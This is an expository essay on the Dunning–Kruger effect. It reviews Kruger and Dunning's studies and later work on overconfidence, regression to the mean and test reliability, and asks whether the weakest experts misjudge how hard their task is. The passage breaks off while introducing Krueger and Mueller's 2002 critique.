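# Do the Worst-Performing Experts Underestimate How Hard Their Task Is? The Dunning–Kruger Effect and Judgements of Difficulty

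## What is being judged: score, rank, difficulty and consistency

The Dunning–Kruger effect concerns how people judge their own performance. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, reported that students with low test scores overrated themselves by a wide margin, while students with high scores underrated themselves a little. The term "Dunning–Kruger pattern" refers only to this result, not to its cause. Kruger and Dunning also proposed the lack-of-insight explanation, which is that noticing errors takes the same skill that poor performers lack. The popular version of the effect overstates the pattern. Yarkoni (2010), in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn't*, pointed out that weak performers think they are much better than they really are, but not better than strong performers.

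People often extend the pattern to say that poor performers also think the task is easier than it is. If that were true of experts, a client or an employer could treat "this is straightforward" as a warning sign.

Suppose ten heart specialists each read the same forty patient files. For each file, they say whether the patient has heart failure and how sure they are, and at the end they say how hard the task was. Whether the weakest specialist found the files easy depends on what "weakest" and "easy" mean, and each word can mean several things.

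### Score, rank and sureness

We first assume there is an answer key, an independent standard for scoring the judgements, which here might be a later examination of each patient. A specialist's actual performance is the number of files she got right, and her estimated score is the number she believes she got right.

A percentile rank is the percentage of the comparison group that a person outperforms, and the estimated percentile rank is the person's guess at it. Kruger and Dunning asked for this guess on a scale where 0 meant "I'm at the very bottom", 50 "I'm exactly average" and 99 "I'm at the very top". A guess about rank is harder to interpret than a guess about a score because it also depends on how the person judges others' performance. A specialist who overestimates her rank may have misjudged her own work, or she may have judged it correctly and underestimated her colleagues' work.

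Researchers have used the word "overconfidence" for different kinds of error, and Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three. Overestimation is believing that one's score is higher than it is, as when a student who got three quiz questions right believes he got five. Overplacement is believing that one ranks higher than one does, as when a student thinks her score is the best in the class although half the class beat it. Overprecision is being too sure of a belief about something such as one's score, whether that belief is too high or too low. In their example, a hundred students are all at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 out of 10, but twenty of them scored above 5. The students are too sure that they did badly, so a person can be overprecise without having a flattering view of herself.

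By Moore and Healy's count, roughly 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation and only about 5% examined overplacement, so general claims about "overconfident" people usually rest on evidence about scores. Psychologists still disagree about how separate the three forms of overconfidence are, and Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) argue that they share a common core. Even if one trait caused all three, they would still be errors about different things.

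Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A specialist who is 90% sure on each of twenty files is well calibrated if she is right on eighteen and too sure if she is right on only fourteen. Moore and Healy object that this file-by-file method cannot tell overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of a single answer is both. They instead asked each person to spread 100% of probability over the eleven possible scores for a whole quiz, from 0 to 10. The average of that spread gives the person's estimated score, and its width shows how sure they are.

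### Hard for whom?

A file can be hard for nearly every specialist, or hard for one specialist in particular. General difficulty is how likely a typical member of the group is to get the task wrong. Personal difficulty is how likely this person is to get it wrong. Moore and Healy build the same division into their model of quiz scores, where they write a person's score as

X = S + L

S is the average score on the quiz and represents how easy it is for everybody. L is the skill or luck that puts a person above or below that average. If specialists get 30 of 40 files right on average and the weakest gets 24, then S is 30 and the weakest specialist's L is −6. General difficulty is 10 errors in 40 files, or 25%. Personal difficulty for the weakest specialist is 16 errors in 40, or 40%.

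When asked "how hard was it?", one specialist may answer for herself and another for the profession. The usual answer scale, from very easy to very hard, adds another problem, because a rating of 7 out of 10 is neither true nor false. Researchers can use such ratings to see whether weak performers give lower ratings than strong ones. But to show that somebody thinks a task is easier *than it is*, they need a judgement in the same units as the measured difficulty, such as a guess at how many files a typical colleague got wrong.

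### Three claims that do not imply one another

The equation helps separate three claims about poor performers that people often confuse. Overestimating one's score is an error about X. Overplacing oneself is an error about L. Underestimating the task's difficulty is an error about S, if difficulty means how hard the task is for people in general.

If "easier" refers to personal difficulty, the claim about difficulty only restates overestimation. A specialist who got 24 of 40 files right but believes she got 29 right therefore believes she made 11 errors instead of 16. The claim adds something new only when it concerns general difficulty or a separate rating of how hard the work felt.

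Two hypothetical specialists, Adler and Brandt, tie for last place with 24 files right. Adler says the files were very hard but that she coped. She thinks she got 29 and a typical colleague got 27. Brandt knows he got 24 but thinks everyone else found the files easy and got about 34.

| | True value for both | Adler's belief | Brandt's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical colleague's score (S) | 30 | 27 | 34 |
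| Own distance from that score (L) | −6 | +2 | −10 |
| Own score (X) | 24 | 29 | 24 |

Adler overestimates her score by 5 files. She also overplaces herself by 8 files, because she believes she is 2 files above the typical colleague when she is 6 below. Yet she thinks the task is harder than it is. Brandt estimates his score correctly and places himself too low, but he thinks the task is easier than it is.

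Because the score is the sum of the two parts, the error about the score is the sum of the errors about the parts. Adler's error of 5 files on her score is her error of 8 about her own standing minus her error of 3 about the task. So a person who both overestimates and overplaces underrates general difficulty only when the overestimation is the larger error, counted in files. Weak performers could therefore show the full Dunning–Kruger pattern, on both score and rank, and still judge the test's difficulty correctly or overrate it.

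This arithmetic assumes that a person's beliefs about their score, their rank and the task's difficulty are consistent. But people answer separate questions on separate scales, and their answers may well be inconsistent. This is a good reason to measure judgements of difficulty directly rather than infer them from judgements of score and rank.

### Why experts are a special case

All of the above would apply equally to ten students taking a quiz. Experts differ from students first in how they are chosen for the sample. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein observe that researchers who study experts at work mostly identify them by peer judgement. A fire captain counts as an expert if colleagues say that the fire would have spread less had he been there instead of someone else. Such judgements can distinguish the highly competent from the mediocre, but they are probably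 too coarse to rank ten respected specialists.

Selection also narrows the spread of skill. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, explain how a sample of only experts can hide a relationship that is plain in the wider population. Professional basketball players, for example, are nearly all tall, so height does little to separate the better from the worse. Kell and Wai also argue that many studies leave out the very best people in a field and so miss real differences at the top.

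A narrow spread of skill makes any ranking noisier. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences and not chance. Jane, in *Classical Measurement Errors*, writes it as the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores, where the observed variance is the true variance plus the error variance. If a specialist has a 75% chance of being right on each of the forty files, luck alone gives the score a variance of 40 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 7.5. In a mixed group of doctors the true scores might have a variance of 22.5, so reliability is 22.5 / 30, or 0.75. Among ten specialists of similar skill the true variance might be only 2.5, so reliability falls to 2.5 / 10, or 0.25, and three-quarters of the variation in scores is chance. The specialist who comes last on these forty files could easily come fifth on the next forty.

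Many experts also have little chance to find out how good they are. Kahneman and Klein hold that intuitive skill develops only where the environment is predictable and people can learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback has to be immediate and accurate. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, name weather forecasters, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as people who work in such conditions. A specialist who writes an opinion on a file and passes it on may never hear how the patient fared. She then cannot learn her own error rate, and she knows even less about her colleagues' error rates, which are what general difficulty means. She can judge only by how the files felt to her, and Kahneman and Klein warn that subjective experience is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

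### When there is no answer key

Some expert work has no answer key. Mellers and colleagues give the examples of a physician's diagnosis, an instructor's grade and a judge's sentence. Kruger and Dunning met a mild form of the problem when they tested students' sense of what is funny, and used professional comedians' ratings as the standard. Where there is no accepted standard, nobody can count right answers, so an expert has no true score to overestimate and no true rank to overplace.

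Researchers can still examine the judgements themselves. Within-expert consistency is how closely an expert repeats the same judgement when shown the same case again. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. The researchers measured consistency by the gap between a doctor's two estimates for the same case. Between-expert agreement is how closely different experts' judgements of the same case match.

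Coherence is whether an expert's separate judgements fit together logically. If she judges that patient A's risk is twice patient B's, and that B's is three times C's, her judgements imply that A's risk is six times C's. If she elsewhere puts it at four times, at least one of her three judgements is wrong, and an observer can know this without examining any of the patients.

An expert can be consistent and agree with other experts but still be wrong. Ten specialists who learned the same mistaken rule will agree with one another. A specialist who writes "50%" on every file is perfectly consistent but useless. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, therefore also require discrimination, meaning that an expert responds differently to different cases, and combine it with consistency in a single ratio. Inconsistency is more informative than consistency, because a specialist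 who puts the same patient at 20% on Monday and at 60% on Thursday, with no new information, cannot be right both times.

General difficulty is also hard to measure, because without right answers there is no error rate. Wide disagreement over a file might mean that the file is hard, that it has more than one defensible answer, or that some specialists use high numbers more freely than others. The question about the ten specialists then has to become whether the one whose two estimates for the repeated files differ most is also the one who calls the job easy.

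## Kruger and Dunning's studies and the lack-of-insight explanation

Kruger and Dunning offered the lack-of-insight explanation to account for why the weakest students overrated themselves the most.

### The argument

The explanation applies to tasks in which doing well depends mostly on knowing the right rules. In such tasks, a person needs the same knowledge to produce a correct answer and to recognise one. For example, someone who does not know the rules of grammar will make grammatical mistakes and fail to notice them, whether they are hers or someone else's. People usually choose the answer that seems best to them, so someone who sees nothing wrong with her answers will assume that they are right and overestimate her score.

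Suppose one of the ten heart specialists wrongly believes that swollen ankles always mean heart failure. She misdiagnoses a patient whose ankles are swollen for another reason. When she rereads the file to check her work, she reads about the swollen ankles again and becomes more confident in her diagnosis.

Kruger and Dunning limit their argument in two ways. It does not cover skills where people can know what to do but be unable to do it, since a golfer with a bad swing can still see where the ball went. People must also know enough to think they can produce an answer, which is why hardly anyone overrates their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs. The argument does apply to specialists reading patient files. But Kruger and Dunning use "incompetent" to mean only less competent than one's peers, and the weakest of ten specialists still knows most of what the other nine know. She should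 therefore notice most of the errors they would notice. If the lack-of-insight explanation is right, the effect should be weaker among specialists than in a group with a wide spread of skill.

### Jokes, logic and grammar

In the first of the four studies, 65 Cornell undergraduates rated how funny 30 jokes were, and Kruger and Dunning compared their ratings with those of eight professional comedians. The reliability of the comedians' ratings was only moderate, at 0.72, and Kruger and Dunning excluded one comedian whose ratings did not correlate positively with the others'. They ranked the students by how closely their ratings matched those of the remaining seven. On average, the 16 students in the bottom quarter were at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 58th.

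The humour study is weak evidence about insight, because a student with unusual taste counts as a poor judge of humour. Kruger and Dunning raised this problem themselves, and chose logic for the second study because logic questions have definite right answers.

In that study, 45 students answered 20 questions from a preparation guide for the law school admission test. On average, they estimated that they had answered 13.3 correctly, close to the true 12.9. The bottom quarter estimated 14.2 but answered only 9.6 correctly. Their scores were at the 12th percentile, but they estimated the 62nd. The top quarter scored at the 86th percentile and estimated the 68th.

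The top quarter also claimed 14.0 correct answers when they had 16.9. So the weakest and strongest students claimed almost the same score, and across the whole group there was almost no correlation between claimed and actual scores. If everybody guesses about 14, the weakest students must overestimate and the strongest must underestimate, even if the weakest are no worse than anyone else at judging their own performance. The statistical objection from regression to the mean starts from this kind of result.

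The third study gave 84 students a 20-item grammar test. This time students had some idea of how they had done, as their claimed and actual scores correlated at 0.54. But the bottom quarter claimed 12.9 correct answers on average when they had 9.2, and they placed their test score at the 61st percentile when it was at the 10th. The top quarter estimated their score accurately, claiming 16.9 when they had 16.4, but put themselves at the 70th percentile when they were at the 89th.

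Four to six weeks later, Kruger and Dunning invited the bottom and top quarters back to grade five other students' tests. If the lack-of-insight explanation is right, people who are bad at grammar should also be bad at grading it. The bottom students did grade less accurately. Their grades had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the top students, and were off by a total of 17.4 points over the five tests, compared with 9.2. This result supports the explanation better than the self-ratings do, because a wish to think well of oneself cannot distort a grade for a stranger's test. The groups were small, though, with 17 and 19 students.

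Afterwards the students looked at their own tests again and re-rated themselves. Top students raised their estimates of their percentile rank, and bottom students did not lower theirs. Kruger and Dunning concluded that the weak students had misjudged their own performance, while the strong students had misjudged everyone else's because they assumed that others would find the right answers too. In the terms used earlier, the strong students had underestimated the test's general difficulty.

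### Teaching the missing skill

The fourth study tested whether people overrate themselves because they lack a skill. If they do, teaching them the skill should lower their estimates of their own performance.

The test had ten logic problems. Each showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and gave a rule, such as that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The student had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer here is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. The 140 students averaged 4.9 correct answers. The 37 students in the bottom quarter averaged 0.3 but thought they had solved 5.5.

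Kruger and Dunning then gave a randomly chosen half of the students a short written lesson on solving such problems, and the other half an unrelated task. All the students then marked each of their own test answers as right or wrong and estimated their results again. In the bottom quarter, students who had the lesson marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who did not.

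| Bottom quarter's estimates | True value | With lesson: before → after | Without lesson: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 0.3 | 5.3 → 1.0 | 5.8 → 6.3 |
| Percentile rank on the test | 13 | 51 → 32 | 55, no real change |
| Percentile rank in logical ability | 13 | 55 → 44 | 55, no real change |

Participants were randomly assigned to the lesson, so the lesson caused the difference. People who learn the rule can see errors they had missed, as they must if the lack-of-insight explanation is correct. Kruger and Dunning also took the result as an answer to the regression objection, because they saw no reason why regression would change self-ratings after the test.

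But the experiment does not show why the students had guessed too high. The lesson taught them how to solve the problems they had just answered, which came close to giving them the answers. A student who had no idea how he had done, and wrote down 5 because it was the middle of the scale, would also have lowered his estimate after the lesson. So would a student who overestimated out of general optimism.

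The lesson also corrected students' estimates of their scores much more than their estimates of their rank. Students who now knew they had solved about one problem in ten still placed their test scores at the 32nd percentile and their logical ability at the 44th. They may have seen how misleading the problems were and assumed that most others had failed too.

Kruger and Dunning added a statistical analysis in which skill at marking one's own answers accounted for the link between low scores and inflated self-ratings. In the bottom quarter, that result follows almost automatically from how marking skill and overestimation are calculated. If a student gets all ten problems wrong but marks *k* of them as right, he has made *k* marking errors and overestimated his score by *k*, so poor marking and overestimation have to go together. The type of problem also matters, because a student who misreads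 what a rule forbids can repeat one mistake ten times, but few experts get nearly every case wrong for a single reason.

### Everyday settings and rewards for accuracy

Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), including Dunning and Kruger, studied the question outside the laboratory in *Why the unskilled are unaware*. In a psychology course, 124 students estimated their results as they handed in an exam marked out of 40. The bottom quarter thought they had scored 30.4 but had scored 22.2, and they placed themselves at the 61st percentile when they were at the 15th. Ehrlinger and colleagues used a second exam five weeks later to measure how much chance had affected scores on the first. Correcting for this reduced the bottom quarter's error in rank by an estimated 5 or so of its 49 points. The correction removes the regression to the mean caused by noisy exam scores, but not the regression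 caused by noisy self-estimates.

They found the same thing at a college debating tournament, where teams debated six rounds before hearing any results. Debaters in the bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. The top quarter also overestimated, thinking they had won 95% when they had won 77%.

Poor performers might know that they did badly and prefer not to admit it. To test this, Ehrlinger and colleagues gave people incentives to estimate their performance accurately. At a shooting competition, they gave a ten-question test of gun knowledge and safety to 46 gun owners, who had on average more than 34 years' experience with firearms. Some could double their $5 payment if their confidence matched their accuracy. In a laboratory study, students could win $100 for naming their exact score on a 20-question logic test, but nobody did. In a third study, some students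 expected a professor to interview them about the reasons for their answers. None of these incentives made estimates more accurate, and in the shooting competition and interview studies, poor performers with an incentive rated themselves even higher than those without one.

These results count against the idea that people were only saving face. But each study had only 42 to 57 people, with about a quarter of them in the group that mattered, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The rewards also do not separate lack of insight from ordinary uncertainty, since someone who cannot tell how he did will guess no better for $100.

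All these people had taken exams, debated or handled guns for years, and had surely heard about some of their failures. Kruger and Dunning suggest that this experience may not help, because people seldom tell others that they are bad at something, and because a failure can have many causes, so it is easy to blame one that has nothing to do with skill. Ehrlinger and colleagues also cite a study that followed a class for a semester. The good students became better at predicting their exam results, but the poorest did not, despite repeated feedback.

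### Errors about oneself and errors about others

Ehrlinger and colleagues used four data sets to find out whether weak students overestimate their rank mainly through errors about themselves or through errors about others: the logic, grammar and card-problem studies from 1999 and their own exam study. In each, students had estimated their own score, the average score and their percentile rank. The researchers first worked out how students combined the two scores when they estimated their rank:

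estimated rank = constant + B₁ × (guess at own score) + B₂ × (guess at average score) + error

With scores as percentages, B₁ averaged 1.00 and B₂ averaged −0.56. A student who guessed one point higher for her own score ranked herself about one percentile higher, and a student who guessed one point higher for the average student's score ranked herself about half a percentile lower. The error term is the part of a student's self-ranking that the two guesses do not explain. Ehrlinger and colleagues then replaced one guess at a time with the true score, left the rest of the equation unchanged, and calculated what rank each student would have claimed.

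The bottom quarter had overestimated their own scores by 32 points. Putting their true scores in the equation lowers their estimated rank from the 58th percentile to the 28th, much closer to their true rank at the 13th. Correcting their guess at the average score instead raises the estimate to the 63rd, because they had overestimated other students too. For the top quarter, either correction raises the estimate from the 74th percentile to about the 80th, against a true rank at the 88th. The calculation is consistent with Kruger and Dunning's claim that weak students misjudge themselves, but it doesn't explain why they do, because general optimism about one's own score would give the same result.

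The data behind the calculation are also relevant to difficulty, because a student who guesses the average score is judging how hard the test is in general. A student whose guess is too high thinks the test is easier than it is.

| Test (scores in %) | True average | Bottom quarter's guess at the average | Top quarter's guess at the average | Bottom quarter's guess at own score | Bottom quarter's true score |
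|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 64.7 | 72.7 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 48.2 |
| Grammar | 66.4 | 68.8 | 77.2 | 64.7 | 45.9 |
| Card problems | 49.1 | 62.7 | 73.9 | 55.3 | 3.2 |
| Exam | 71.2 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 76.0 | 55.5 |

Both the weakest and the strongest students underestimated how hard the tests were for others. The weakest did so on all four tests. The strongest did so on three, by a wider margin than the weakest, and judged the difficulty about right only on the logic test.

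The table also shows that people's answers to separate questions can conflict. On all four tests, the bottom quarter guessed that their own score was below the average, yet placed themselves between the 53rd and 62nd percentiles, which is above the middle. A researcher who asked only one of these questions could have concluded that they thought themselves better than most or worse than most, depending on the question.

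### Trained professionals

Apart from the gun owners, the participants in these studies were students. Evidence about professionals is more limited, partly because of how researchers have collected it. To find the Dunning–Kruger pattern, they need an answer key, a self-estimate in the same units as the score, and a comparison between weaker and stronger members of the profession.

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. After brief introductions, each expert privately rated everyone present, including themselves, from 0 ("no expertise") to 10 ("highly expert"), based on how well they expected each person to do on questions about the workshop's topic. The experts then answered five to ten numerical questions, and the researchers measured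 how far each best guess was from the truth.

The experts' ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, even in workshops where most people were strangers and had heard only a minute or so about each other's careers. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Across the workshops, the correlation between an expert's standing among colleagues and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the experts discussed the questions, and from −0.47 to 0.12 when they answered again afterwards. A negative correlation means that better-regarded experts made smaller errors. None of the correlations with error size was statistically significant, although with 13 to 25 people in a workshop a modest real relationship would be easy to miss.

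This is a failure of self-knowledge, but not the Dunning–Kruger pattern. Most experts rated themselves slightly lower than their colleagues did, and those of lower standing were more modest. Burgman and colleagues did not compare the most accurate experts with the least accurate. The experts also gave their ratings before they saw the questions, so they had not yet made any errors they could fail to notice. They seem to have judged themselves and one another largely by years of experience. Experts can misjudge how well they will do because their whole profession relies on the same unreliable signs of skill, even if the weakest have no less insight into their own ability than the rest.

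*Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) is a systematic review of 17 studies, most of them of trainees or practising doctors. The studies included 20 comparisons between participants' ratings of their own skills and an outside measure. In 13, the relationship was weak, absent or inverse. In the other seven, participants who rated themselves higher tended to do better.

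A weak correlation between self-rating and performance could also arise if doctors of every level were equally unsure, so it does not by itself show that the worst doctors overrate themselves. Only a few of the studies compare good with poor performance. In the largest of these, 311 trainee family doctors predicted their marks on an exam, and those in the lowest quarter were worse than the others at recognising what they needed to learn. In another, 22 newly qualified British doctors judged themselves more accurately on the clinical skills they performed well than on those they performed badly. Among 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who injected a model knee, the more confident ones did slightly worse (correlation −0.25).

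Other results conflict with these. In one survey, 414 paediatricians and paediatric gynaecologists looked at photographs and descriptions of possible child sexual abuse. Those who called themselves skilled matched an expert panel on all seven interpretations, and the others matched it on five. Davis and colleagues call the studies they reviewed "suboptimal in quality". Only one study mentioned keeping the outside assessor unaware of the doctor's self-rating, and many used questionnaires that nobody had tested beforehand.

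Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, point out that medical studies often ask doctors whether they are "somewhat" or "very" confident, and that such answers cannot show that anyone is too confident. They accept that the Dunning–Kruger pattern occurs in medicine and explain it by lack of insight, but they support this explanation with the general argument about knowledge and the work on students, not with an experiment on doctors.

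In a more recent survey, *GPs’ understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions*, general practitioners estimated how much common treatments help and harm patients. They did badly on the whole, and many were wrong by enough to affect their decisions. But 64.8% reported low or very low confidence in their answers, and only 5.0% were quite or very confident. The more confident GPs were a little more accurate, with a correlation of 0.275.

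A survey of 100 nurses, *Diabetes Care Knowledge-Practice Gap Among Primary Healthcare Nurses in Saudi Arabia*, also seems to support this conclusion. It classifies 20% of the nurses as underconfident and 13% as overconfident, but its method almost entirely determined that result. The researchers split the nurses at the median of each measure, and because of ties, 57 nurses counted as high in knowledge and 50 as high in confidence. That difference of 7 accounts for the whole gap between 20 and 13. With a median split, neither error can be much more common than the other, however overconfident the nurses are.

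Dentistry is a harder test for the lack-of-insight explanation, because a filling depends on manual skill as well as knowledge. By Kruger and Dunning's account, a clumsy dentist who knows what a good filling looks like should be able to see that hers is bad. Leinonen, Leinonen and colleagues (2026), in *Dental Practitioners’ Skill Confidence, Arousal, and Filling Quality Under Time Pressure*, had 18 dentists and 24 dental students fill cavities in artificial teeth and rate their own work, which the researchers then assessed. The participants' ratings were unrelated to the researchers'. In the group that used the conventional technique under time pressure, 36% of the fillings by less confident participants were good and none of those by confident ones were, although that group had only 21 people. Some of the faults were gaps of a fraction of a millimetre, so participants may have missed them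 because they were hard to see, not because they lacked the knowledge to recognise them.

Fraundorf and colleagues also describe an error that experts can make even when they are not among the weakest. People tend to assume they know an answer if it comes to mind easily. This usually works for doctors, because the right diagnosis often comes quickly. But a wrong diagnosis that comes just as quickly may feel no different. The case then seems easy to the doctor, even though she may have all the knowledge needed to find the mistake if she stopped to look.

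## How imperfect correlation and general optimism produce the same pattern

The Dunning–Kruger pattern can also appear in a group where everyone is equally bad at judging themselves. This happens when people's guesses about their own results are only loosely related to those results and people are optimistic on the whole.

### An example in which everyone has the same insight

Suppose that everyone who takes a test guesses their percentile rank by the same rule:

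guessed rank = 62 + 0.2 × (actual rank − 50) + noise

A person in the middle of the group guesses 62 on average, and a person who ranks ten points higher guesses only two points higher. The noise is a random error that is as large for strong people as for weak ones. It is positive as often as negative, so it cancels out when a researcher averages the guesses of a quarter of the group.

The bottom quarter's average rank is 12.5, so its average guess is 62 + 0.2 × (12.5 − 50) = 54.5, which is 42 points too high. The top quarter's average rank is 87.5 and its average guess is 69.5, which is 18 points too low. In Kruger and Dunning's logic study, the bottom quarter guessed 50 points too high and the top quarter 18 points too low.

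| | Bottom quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rank | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| Guess with regression only | 42.5 (+30) | 47.5 (+10) | 52.5 (−10) | 57.5 (−30) |
| Guess with regression and general optimism | 54.5 (+42) | 59.5 (+22) | 64.5 (+2) | 69.5 (−18) |

The middle row shows regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) illustrate this in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* with the heights and weights of 100 people. The 25 shortest people are not also the 25 lightest, so on average they rank higher for weight than for height, and the reverse is true of the tallest. The imperfect correlation is enough to explain this. In the same way, people with the lowest scores will on average guess a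 rank closer to the middle than their real one.

The bottom row adds the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to place themselves above the middle of their group. Magnus and Peresetsky (2021), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, cite one survey in which 42% of engineers put their work in the top 5% among their peers and another in which 94% of college professors called their performance above average. Most people can beat the average score when a few terrible scores pull it down. But percentile ranks must average about 50, so a group whose average percentile guess is 62 is too optimistic. In the example, this optimism adds 12 points to everyone's guess, which increases the bottom quarter's error and reduces the top quarter's.

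Regression alone would make the errors at the top and the bottom equally large, so Kruger and Dunning argued in 1999 that it could not be the whole explanation. But guesses regress towards the average guess, which need not be the 50th percentile. McIntosh and Della Sala point out that the average guess in the humour study was about 65, which is far from the bottom quarter's true rank and fairly close to the top quarter's.

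In the logic study, the weakest group overestimated itself by 50 points and the strongest underestimated itself by 18. These errors fit a general optimism of 16 points plus a regression of 34 points in each direction, since 34 + 16 = 50 and 34 − 16 = 18. The grammar study gives almost the same numbers, 16 and 35. Any two errors can be split in this way, so the arithmetic does not prove that optimism and regression caused them. But it does show that lopsided errors are no evidence for the lack-of-insight explanation. That explanation requires the weakest people's guesses to be less closely related to reality than the strongest people's, and other tests are needed to detect this.

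### Why guesses bunch together

A low correlation does not flatten the line by itself. How much the average guess rises with each extra point of score also depends on how widely the guesses are spread:

slope = correlation × (spread of guesses ÷ spread of scores)

Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, simulated 1,000 people whose true skill had an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Each person's guess was their true skill plus a random error with a standard deviation of 30. The correlation between guess and skill was only about 0.45, but the guesses were more than twice as spread out as the skill, so the slope of guess against skill was still 1. Individuals were often badly wrong, yet weak and strong people were both right on average, so the Dunning–Kruger pattern did not appear.

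Real guesses are much more tightly bunched. In *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017) asked economics students in Maastricht to predict an exam grade on a scale from 0 to 10. The grades had a standard deviation of 2.01, and the predictions only 0.86. The correlation is fairly high, at about 0.54, but the slope of predicted against actual grades is only 0.54 × 0.86 / 2.01 = 0.23. On a percentile scale, guesses can't be much more spread out than the ranks themselves, so an imperfect correlation nearly always makes the slope less than 1.

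It can be reasonable for people to guess that their skill is close to average. Greenberg and Cobeta describe someone who has never played darts, whose best guess is that she is average among beginners. If her first three darts miss, she should lower that guess only a little, because decent players miss too. She should conclude that she is terrible only after a hundred terrible throws. Until then, she will overrate herself if she is bad and underrate herself if she is good. People with little evidence about their own skill can therefore produce the pattern without any error of reasoning.

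Greenberg and Cobeta compared this account with data from 1,817 Americans, who did intelligence tasks and guessed how many of 100 people of their own age and gender they would beat on an IQ test. The bottom quarter guessed 63 on average and the top quarter guessed 70. A simulation in which people pulled their guesses towards the average and then added 6 IQ points of optimism closely reproduced the real pattern of guesses. The researchers chose both amounts to fit the data, so the match shows that the two assumptions are enough to produce the pattern, but not that they are true. They say Kruger and Dunning's explanation might still be right.

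### Luck in the test score

A test score is partly luck, and luck weakens the correlation between scores and guesses. The standard formula for this attenuation, or weakening, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of guesses)

where the true correlation is the one researchers would find if neither measure contained any chance.

Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues (*How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations*, 2017) tested the scientific reasoning of 1,154 people, from first-year students to professors. Participants rated how well they could answer each of 25 questions, then took the test. The test had a reliability of 0.84 and the ratings had a reliability of 0.93, and the correlation between them was 0.60. Correcting for unreliability gives a true correlation of about 0.60 / √(0.84 × 0.93) = 0.68. Random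 error therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 0.60 and a perfect 1, and people's self-knowledge is imperfect even after the correction.

Luck matters far more in a group of similar experts. The ten heart specialists' scores had a reliability of only 0.25. Even if every specialist knew her own skill perfectly and reported the number of files that a person with her skill gets right on average, the observed correlation between reports and scores would be only √0.25 = 0.5.

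The lowest scorer got 24 files right when the average was 30. With a reliability of 0.25, only a quarter of the 6-file shortfall reflects a real lack of skill, on average, and the rest is bad luck. Someone with her skill would therefore be expected to get about 28.5 files right. If she estimates 28.5, she seems to have overestimated her score by 4.5 files, although she judged her skill correctly. In a group of doctors with more varied skill, the same average and a reliability of 0.75, a doctor who scored 24 would have an expected score of 25.5, and would seem to have overestimated by only 1.5. So the more similar a group of experts are in skill, the more overconfident luck alone will make the worst of them look.

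The distortion arises because researchers usually use the same score twice, first to decide who is weak and then to calculate how far each person overestimated. Bad luck on the test makes a person look both less skilled and more overconfident. Feld and colleagues work out how much this changes the slope that researchers find when they plot overestimation against test scores:

bias = −(1 + β) × (variance of luck ÷ variance of scores)

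Here β is the true slope, or how much overconfidence changes with each extra point of real skill. If overconfidence is unrelated to skill, β is 0. If luck accounts for half the variance of the scores, the bias is −0.5, so each extra point on the test appears to reduce overestimation by half a point even when there is no real relationship. For the ten specialists, luck accounts for three-quarters of the variance and the bias is −0.75, which is why a shortfall of 6 files produced an apparent overestimate of 4.5.

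This calculation applies to predictions that people make before a test. Afterwards, they know some of their luck, such as whether they had revised the right topics, but not whether their blind guesses were correct. Feld and colleagues conclude that the bias in estimates made after the test is probably smaller but does not disappear.

A second, independent measure of skill removes this bias. Feld and colleagues used students' average first-year grades, the last of which was given eight months before the exam, so luck on the exam should not have affected them. The 67 students analysed had predicted their exam grades four weeks ahead, with a chance to win a €20 voucher if they came within 0.25 points. Each extra grade point was associated with 0.77 points less overestimation before the correction and 0.60 points less after it. The corrected line implies that a student with a skill level of 4.5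 overestimates their grade by about 1.8 points, while one with a skill level of 7.8 underestimates it by about 0.2.

The pattern therefore survives when researchers remove the effect of luck in the test. But a slope of −0.60 only means that predictions rise by 0.4 points for each point of skill, which would also happen if strong and weak students had an equally vague idea, a month before the exam, of how they would do. McIntosh, Moore and Della Sala (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, also measured skill in a separate block of trials and still found that weaker performers overestimated more. They note that a separate measure cannot remove the regression caused by noise in people's guesses about themselves.

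### Krueger and Mueller's correction and the reply

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, were the first to propose that regression and the better-than-average effect together explain the 1999 results. (Joachim Krueger and Justin Kruger are different people.) Krueger and Mueller repeated the experiment with an easy and a difficult test, using one score to measure each person's skill and another to calculate their error.

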